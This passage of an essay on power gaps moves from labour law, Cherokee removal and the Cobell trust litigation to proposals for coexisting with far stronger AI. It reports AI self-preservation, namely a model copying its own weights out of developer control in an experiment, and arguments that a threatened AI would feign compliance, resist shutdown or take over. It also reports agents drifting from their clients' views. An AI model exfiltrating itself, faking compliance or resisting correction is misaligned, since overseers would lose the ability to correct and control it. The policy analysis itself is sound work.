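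From the beginning, the Act left out farm workers and domestic servants, who were among the easiest people to exploit. Its penalties are also mild. An employer who illegally dismisses an organiser normally owes her lost pay minus what she earned elsewhere. If she earned $40,000 a year, found another job at $30,000 and won her case two years later, the employer would owe $20,000, which may be much less than a union would have cost. Union membership fell from nearly 30% of workers in 1955 to 10.7% by about 2018. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

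A third-party enforcer protects the weaker side only if it has some reason to do so. The state was stronger than both employers and workers long before 1935, but during the Pullman strike of 1894 the federal government got a court order against the strikers and sent troops to break the strike. By 1935 millions of workers were voting for a president and a Congress that wanted their support.

### The Cherokees and Georgia

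The Cherokees of the American Southeast once had leverage over the United States, as Chief Justice John Marshall describes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). During the Revolutionary War, Congress feared that Indian nations would fight for Britain and worked anxiously to keep their friendship. The Cherokees did side with Britain. After the war, Marshall writes, the United States wanted peace but "did not feel its necessity so strongly", and could "assume a higher tone". In the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), the Cherokees accepted American protection and let Congress regulate their trade. None of the chiefs could sign his name, so Marshall thought an interpreter had probably explained the terms.

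Later treaties guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land. But in 1802, according to Levy's *Cherokee Indian Cases*, the federal government also promised Georgia to end Cherokee land claims there. By the late 1820s the Cherokees had farms, schools, courts and a constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia passed laws annexing their territory, abolishing their government and barring Indians from testifying in most cases involving white people. The Cherokees asked President Andrew Jackson to enforce the treaties. According to their U.S. Supreme Court complaint in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), they were told he had "no power to protect them against the laws of Georgia".

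The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could not hear the complaint. The Constitution allowed foreign states to sue Georgia there, but Marshall held that the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent" nation. He compared their relation to the United States to "that of a ward to his guardian". Someone can go to court on behalf of a child whose guardian steals from him, but this ruling left the Cherokees without a court to go to. Marshall also doubted that judges could properly restrain Georgia's "physical force", and wrote that if the Cherokees had rights, "this is not the tribunal in which those rights are to be asserted".

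The next case, *Worcester*, reached the Court because Georgia had imprisoned two white missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, who could appeal against their convictions. Georgia had sentenced them to four years of hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. This time Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and that a weak nation does not give up its right to govern itself by accepting a stronger one's protection.

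Georgia ignored the decision and kept the missionaries in prison. Jackson did not enforce it. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* quotes him as writing that the Court "cannot coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate". It treats the more famous line, in which he dares Marshall to enforce the decision himself, as a misquotation. Historians still argue about what the law required Jackson to do.

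After widespread criticism, Georgia's governor pardoned the missionaries in January 1833, and they gave up their campaign. This outcome did not help the Cherokees, but Jackson's government had its own reason to want the dispute settled. South Carolina had just declared federal tariffs void within its borders, and Jackson didn't want Georgia to join it in defying federal authority.

In December 1835 American officials found a minority of Cherokees who thought resistance was hopeless. According to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears?*, twenty men, none of them an elected official of the Cherokee Nation, signed away all its land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land further west. More than 15,000 Cherokees protested. The Senate ratified the treaty by one vote, and in 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokees and forced them to leave. Butler, one of the missionaries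 Georgia had imprisoned, travelled with them and estimated that over 4,000 died, nearly a fifth of the population.

The federal government was a third party stronger than both Georgia and the Cherokees. It had promised to protect the Cherokees, but it wanted them to leave. It cared enough about legality to get a signed treaty, but it chose who would sign for the Cherokees.

### Suing the trustee

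The federal government could have intervened in the Cherokees' dispute with Georgia, but Native Americans with a claim against the federal government itself had nobody stronger to turn to. Under an 1887 law, the government divided many reservations into individual plots and held them in trust. It collected the income from grazing, timber and oil, and was supposed to pass it on to the owners.

A century later, the government could not say how many accounts it held or how much was in each. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) also describes how inheritance had split 58,000 tracts of land into more than 1.4 million shares, and how the Treasury allowed records to be destroyed once they were more than six years and seven months old. Whistleblowers said that officials had stolen some of the money or mixed it with other government funds, according to *Native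 American Trust Fund Massive Mismanagement* (2016), from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. In 1996 the banker Elouise Cobell and others sued on behalf of more than 300,000 account holders.

In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the government had breached its fiduciary duties. In September 2003 he ordered it to account for the money under the eye of a court monitor. A month later Congress, objecting that compliance could cost over $6 billion, suspended any duty to produce such an account. The suspension would last until the end of 2004 unless Congress defined the duty sooner. A private trustee who lost in court could not suspend his own duty in this way. The federal appeals court in Washington then struck down most of the order. In 2006 it removed Lamberth from the case because his fierce language about the Interior Department, which managed the land, might suggest bias.

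The next judge, James Robertson, ruled in 2008 that a proper account was impossible with the money Congress had provided. The account holders claimed about $47 billion, most of it for what the government had gained by using their money. Robertson found their calculation inconsistent because it used the government's estimate of the money that came in but not its estimate of the money that went out. He awarded $455.6 million, less than 1% of the claim. In 2009 the appeals court overturned his finding that a proper account was impossible and told him to get the best one that limited government funds allowed, which left the government, as defendant, in control of the budget for working out what it owed.

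The two sides settled that December for $3.4 billion. Congress had to approve the deal and did so in December 2010, after the parties had extended the deadline eight times. About $1.4 billion was for the account holders and landowners, and $2 billion for buying up small shares of land. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2011) expected payments to as many as half a million people, or an average of about $2,800 each before legal fees. The government agreed to pay much more than Robertson's award partly because the settlement also ended claims he had not considered, that it had mismanaged the land and other assets.

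### Why the government paid

The courts made the largest difference. Unlike Marshall's court, which declined to hear the Cherokees, judges in the 1990s agreed to hear the account holders. They could not force Congress to provide money, but they publicly declared that the government had broken its duty and let the case continue until a settlement looked better than another decade of litigation.

The courts were also enforcing duties that the government had accepted. In 1994 Congress passed a law to reform the trust accounts. An early version would have required proper accounts only in future, but Congress dropped that limit, and judges later held that the duty went back to 1938. A government that expects citizens to keep contracts and obey judgments has some interest in doing the same, but Congress still suspended its duty when the estimated cost rose to $6 billion. The whole settlement cost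 about 0.1% of one year's federal spending, whereas complying in the 1830s would have required Georgia to give up all the land it wanted.

Outside sympathy probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. FCNL lobbied Congress to approve the settlement, and Native Americans had too few votes to pass it themselves. Sympathy did not stop the Cherokee removal treaty, though one more vote against it in the Senate would have. Even then, Georgia might have driven the Cherokees out anyway.

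Native nations' later victories mostly fit the idea that weak parties do better when a stronger body has authority over both sides. In the twentieth century the Supreme Court revived *Worcester*, which became the tribes' most powerful weapon against state and local governments, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. The federal government will now usually enforce such rulings against a state. The tribes have had much less protection against Congress. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with them. In 1980 it upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in breach of a treaty, but the Sioux wanted the land back and have refused the money.

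Cobell's case is a partial exception, since the government judged its own conduct and still paid. This was possible because the government was made up of people with separate powers and careers. Lamberth could rule against the Interior Department without losing his job, and officials generally obeyed court orders they disliked. A single agent as strong as the federal government would have no such divisions, so the people it had wronged would have to persuade the agent itself.

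## Proposals for living with an extreme gap

Most proposals for avoiding dependence on a far more powerful agent would spread capability widely, bring powerful AI agents under the law, rely on the strong agent's own values, put some protections beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, or stop the gap from growing.

### Keeping capability widely spread

Some technologists think people should deliberately favour inventions that spread power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues trace how military technology has concentrated and spread power in the past. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could rule everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of people, and rulers then needed those people to fight.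 Armoured horsemen concentrated power again, until cheap firearms made mass armies useful.

Many of these inventions help people protect what is theirs. Encryption takes almost no time to apply, but breaking it could take a supercomputer hundreds of years. Solar panels and home batteries make it harder for anyone to cut off a household's electricity. Ultraviolet lamps could help stop engineered diseases from spreading through the air. The right cryptography might also let people run their own AI systems on rented computers without the owners seeing what they do.

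A strong enough defense can remove the reason to attack people, even if they can't hurt the attacker. In the repeated game, the strong party got 4 by taking and 3 a round by keeping the peace. Arming the weak lowers what the strong party gets after a fight, while a good defense lowers the 4. Once taking is worth less than 3, the strong party has no reason to attack. Critics are half right when they reply that being hard to attack gives people no leverage. Encryption won't keep a secret from someone who can beat it out of you, and peasants with guns gained influence because they could kill a knight. Good defenses are also rare outside mathematics, and human bodies are easy to damage.

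*Building Political Superintelligence*, by a political economist at Stanford, applies the same idea to democracy. The essay proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would watch council meetings, track what representatives do between elections, comment on draft regulations and suggest how to vote. One of the worst effects of a wide power gap is that people can no longer judge what their rulers are doing, and these delegates would help them do so.

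The author's experiments with AI agents are fairly discouraging. Agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists, so an AI delegate might not keep its client's opinions. Agents advising on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse their advice. When the author asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded a constitution of under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done.

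*Building Political Superintelligence* treats these as design problems, which they may well be. Ownership looks harder to fix, because the company that runs a delegate can change it at any time, and a citizen might want the delegate to file a complaint against that company. The essay suggests something like a fiduciary duty to the citizen, with technical safeguards that would make a breach detectable.

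Spreading capability also spreads the means to do harm. Suppose that each year one in 10 million holders of some technology would use it to try to cause a catastrophe. We could expect one attempt every 100,000 years if 100 governments held it, but ten a year if 100 million people did. Supporters of d/acc would answer that defences should therefore come first, but that works only against threats for which somebody has found a defence.

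It also wouldn't help those who can't use what they receive. A small child or a person with severe dementia can't instruct a delegate, and a chicken on a factory farm gains nothing when every human has a brilliant assistant. They would still need someone to act for them and someone else to check that person's conduct.

### Giving AI agents rights and duties

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect conflict if companies build AI systems that are as capable as people but have different goals. Humans would want to switch off or retrain such a system, and it would have reason to stop them. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

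One proposal is to give AI systems some of the rights corporations already have, so that they could make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. Without these rights, an AI system that discovered a cancer drug couldn't count on getting anything in return, because it could own nothing and take nobody to court. If AI systems had these rights, they and humans could make many small trades, and a side that attacked the other would lose the later trades.

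The repeated game shows how this might work. Suppose that peace without trade is worth only 2 a round to an AI system, attacking is worth 4 once, and every later round is worth 1. The system has reason to keep the peace only if its discount factor, δ, is at least

(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 2/3.

If trade makes peace worth 3.5 a round, the threshold for δ falls to 1/6. But if the system becomes strong enough to get 3.5 a round after winning a war, no δ below 1 is high enough, however well the courts protect its property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* concedes that these rights are "not a panacea".

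In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a "synthetic social contract" with more generous terms. She argues that threatening to delete an AI system secures its obedience only if it wants to survive and humans permanently keep an advantage in information and force. She thinks humans can't keep that advantage over a superintelligence, so a threatened system would pretend to comply until it could safely stop. Part of her evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which, in one setting, the model Claude 3 Opus took 35% to 80% of its opportunities to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's control. That model is now old, and the opportunities were artificial.

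Under Sekatskaya's contract, deleting a digital agent would be a crime, and the agent would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for harm it caused. Humans would extend these rights gradually, as each side proved trustworthy to the other.

Sekatskaya gives two reasons why such an agent might keep to the contract even if it outgrew the state. The first is that it would still need people to run power grids and supply chains. But she accepts that robots might eventually do all of this, so this reason would weaken as machines improved. The second, which is more durable, is that digital agents would police one another, since each would be safer if none could take over. In the simplest contest formula, nine equal agents acting together have a 90% chance of defeating a tenth.

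However, those nine agents have a reason to protect one another, but not necessarily humans. In Weingast's model, a ruler can safely rob one group if he shares the proceeds with the other. Digital agents could likewise enforce each other's property rights while dividing up everything humans owned. Sekatskaya says the contract can't guarantee peace, though she thinks permanent control is certain to fail.

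Some people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that, under American law, this worry doesn't arise for AI systems with the status of corporations, because a state can dissolve a corporation at its discretion. It arises only if the law recognises some AI systems as natural persons, whose basic rights no state can revoke.

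Even then, Alexander and Simon think the law would allow an off-switch that suspended a system and saved its weights and current state so it could resume later. Courts already allow quarantine, detention before trial and the involuntary commitment of dangerous patients. A kill-switch that destroyed the system would be much harder to justify. They add that a cooperative system with rights may be easier to switch off, even with the legal paperwork, than a system that has no rights and resists.

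This convincingly answers the legal worry but not the practical one. Permission to press a switch is useful only if the switch works, and if an agent were stronger than the state, the switch would work only when the agent let people use it.

### Relying on the strong agent's values

Whether a far more powerful agent would be willing to respect others' boundaries would depend on what it cared about. In the essay *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith suggests that hard power and ethics are what make a boundary, such as the one around a person's body or home, hold against a stronger agent. The "Clippy" of the title is an imagined AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky expects systems like this to have all of the hard power and none of the ethics, so no boundary would stop them.

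Carlsmith does not promise that AI systems will be any better, but he argues that many humans already have this ethics, and that it involves more than wanting good things to exist. A utilitarian with unlimited power might also replace everybody with something that produced more happiness. Niceness, as Carlsmith uses the word, gives other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. Liberals add that people may do as they please within their own sphere, so neighbours may not stop a man from collecting stamps in his living room, even if they think he is wasting his life.

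Carlsmith then imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose passion is making paperclips. They are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. Through honest trade and persuasion they become more powerful than all other groups combined, and everybody somehow knows that they will keep respecting other people's basic rights. The others live securely and have far more than people do today, while most of the future's resources become paperclips.

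Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a massacre. People may use violence against an invader, but may only compete with a lawful rival who wants different things. The example also shows that the strong agent's liberal values would protect people's lives and property but not their influence over the future. Carlsmith allows that a world with secure property rights could lose love, joy and even consciousness.

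Carlsmith notes that the practical rewards of tolerance, such as avoiding costly fights, often depend on the parties having comparable power. Beyond a certain gap, only ethical reasons for tolerance remain, and the weak depend on the goodwill of the strong, like a slave with a kindly master. Carlsmith's example avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone knows the paperclip-makers will behave. He thinks there may be important stages on the way to very powerful AI when humans and AI systems still have comparable power, so it would be premature to dismiss the practical case for treating those systems well.

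Goodwill might also last longer than the master's example suggests. Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop you caring about babies. She thinks people with a moral sense would refuse it even for a reward, because they would judge the change wrong by their current values. An agent that could rewrite its own mind would have the same reason to keep values it truly held. But a system that cared only about paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about people, so its original values matter a great deal, and outsiders can't easily check them.

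### Entrenching protections in advance

Constitutions already protect people who could be outvoted. Wyoming and California each have two US senators, although California has nearly 70 times as many people, and the Bill of Rights puts some decisions beyond an ordinary vote in Congress. Goldstein and Salib take these as models for a democracy with AI voters. The law could cap AI systems' combined share of the vote, or require each new system to have basic liberal values or randomly varied political opinions. They think many such rules would have to be constitutional, so that a temporary majority couldn't repeal them.

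A cap stops copied voters from outvoting everyone else, but people can still gain influence by creating AI voters. Suppose 100 million humans vote and the law limits AI systems to a third of the total. The AI votes then count as 50 million, however many systems there are. Someone who created nine out of every ten AI voters would control 45 million of the 150 million votes, and would need only about 29% of the remaining votes to win a majority. The cap therefore also needs a limit on copying, or a rule like the one about varied opinions.

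A party might accept such limits before it knows that it will be strong. Goldstein and Salib draw on an argument from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If nobody can be sure of winning, and a struggle over the rules could ruin what everyone shares, all sides should prefer rules that prevent the struggle. This is a good reason to write the rules early, but a party that is already certain of winning has no reason to keep them on this argument. Madison's argument about dominant factions has the same limitation.

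Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending that clause before then. If some AI systems turned out to be persons, a permanent cap on their votes might come to look similarly unjust.

### Preventing or slowing the growth of the gap

All these difficulties would be smaller if no agent became so strong. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no pause followed. Some campaigners now want the major countries to sign a treaty not to build dangerous AI. Under the treaty, governments would monitor the specialised chips that AI needs, and could shut down data centres if one side broke the agreement.

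Sekatskaya describes some industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as proposing to slow AI development when safety testing falls behind, but not to stop it. In her account, they also maintain that people can control AI, even if it is difficult.

Even a slowdown could make a large difference. If the firm took three years to double its strength relative to the state, rather than one, it would need about 20 years to overtake the state rather than seven. A court could hear several cases in that time.

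Sekatskaya agrees that a permanent, worldwide freeze on superintelligence would be the safest choice in the abstract, but she sees virtually no chance of it because each government fears that a rival would go ahead. *Building Political Superintelligence* is equally dismissive of an international pause, and its author would rather build institutions faster than slow down AI. (The author earns consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z's crypto arm, and says the writing is independent of this work.) Alexander and Simon are more open to a ban, and offer their work on AI rights as a fallback in case someone builds such systems anyway.

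A treaty is harder to enforce when cheats expect to gain more. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly breaking the treaty and would lose 5 if the others caught and stopped it. Cheating is worthwhile on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. If winning the race were worth 100, that chance would have to be above 95%. Monitoring therefore has to be strictest when cheating could give a government a decisive advantage over everyone else.

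But a government would have much less to gain from cheating if it expected to lose control of the system it built. If success were as likely to bring a loss of 100 as a gain of 100, it would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. A treaty would therefore need less enforcement if governments agreed about the danger, and would be much harder to maintain if they didn't.

Such a treaty would also give some body the power to inspect and close the world's most important data centres. Like any third-party enforcer, that body might abuse its power, although its inspectors could come from rival countries that had reason to watch one another.

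### Which proposals can be combined

Spreading capability and slowing its growth depend on each other. Wide access keeps a balance only if new systems can't overpower all the copies already in use, and if the leading developer has to share its new systems. Both conditions probably require a binding agreement, monitoring of chips and a way to stop a developer that breaks the rules. So people who favour wide access because they think a treaty is unrealistic may still need most of what the treaty would contain.

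Wide access fits less well with capped votes and limits on copying. Once anyone can download a capable system and run it in private, nobody can reliably count the copies. Encryption makes counting even harder, because the same tools that protect dissidents also hide illegal copies. A society could register only the systems that vote or own property, but then the unregistered ones would escape the duties that come with rights.

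The proposals for AI rights conflict over the off-switch. Sekatskaya wants to protect digital agents from any interference they haven't agreed to, including interruption by their developers. Under Alexander and Simon's proposal, the law would impose an off-switch whether or not the system agreed. A system might accept the switch in advance as a condition of legal recognition, much as a driver accepts breath tests in return for a licence. Corporate-style rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose avoid the conflict because the state could dissolve the holder, but this would make them less reassuring to a system that feared deletion.

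Property rights for AI agents could also defeat an attempt to limit the gap. Suppose AI agents own 1% of all wealth and increase it by 20% a year by reinvesting what they earn, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. After about 30 years they would own half of all wealth without breaking a law, like Carlsmith's paperclip-makers. Taxes on very large holdings could prevent this, but only if the government started collecting them while it was still stronger than the owners.

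Most of these combinations depend on timing. Trade, mutual policing and constitutional limits work best before anyone is sure of winning. If nothing else can stop a strong agent, only its own values can protect people from it. Developers would need time to learn how to give AI systems good values and to test whether they had succeeded, so people who plan to rely on those values have as much reason to want a slowdown as people who don't trust them.
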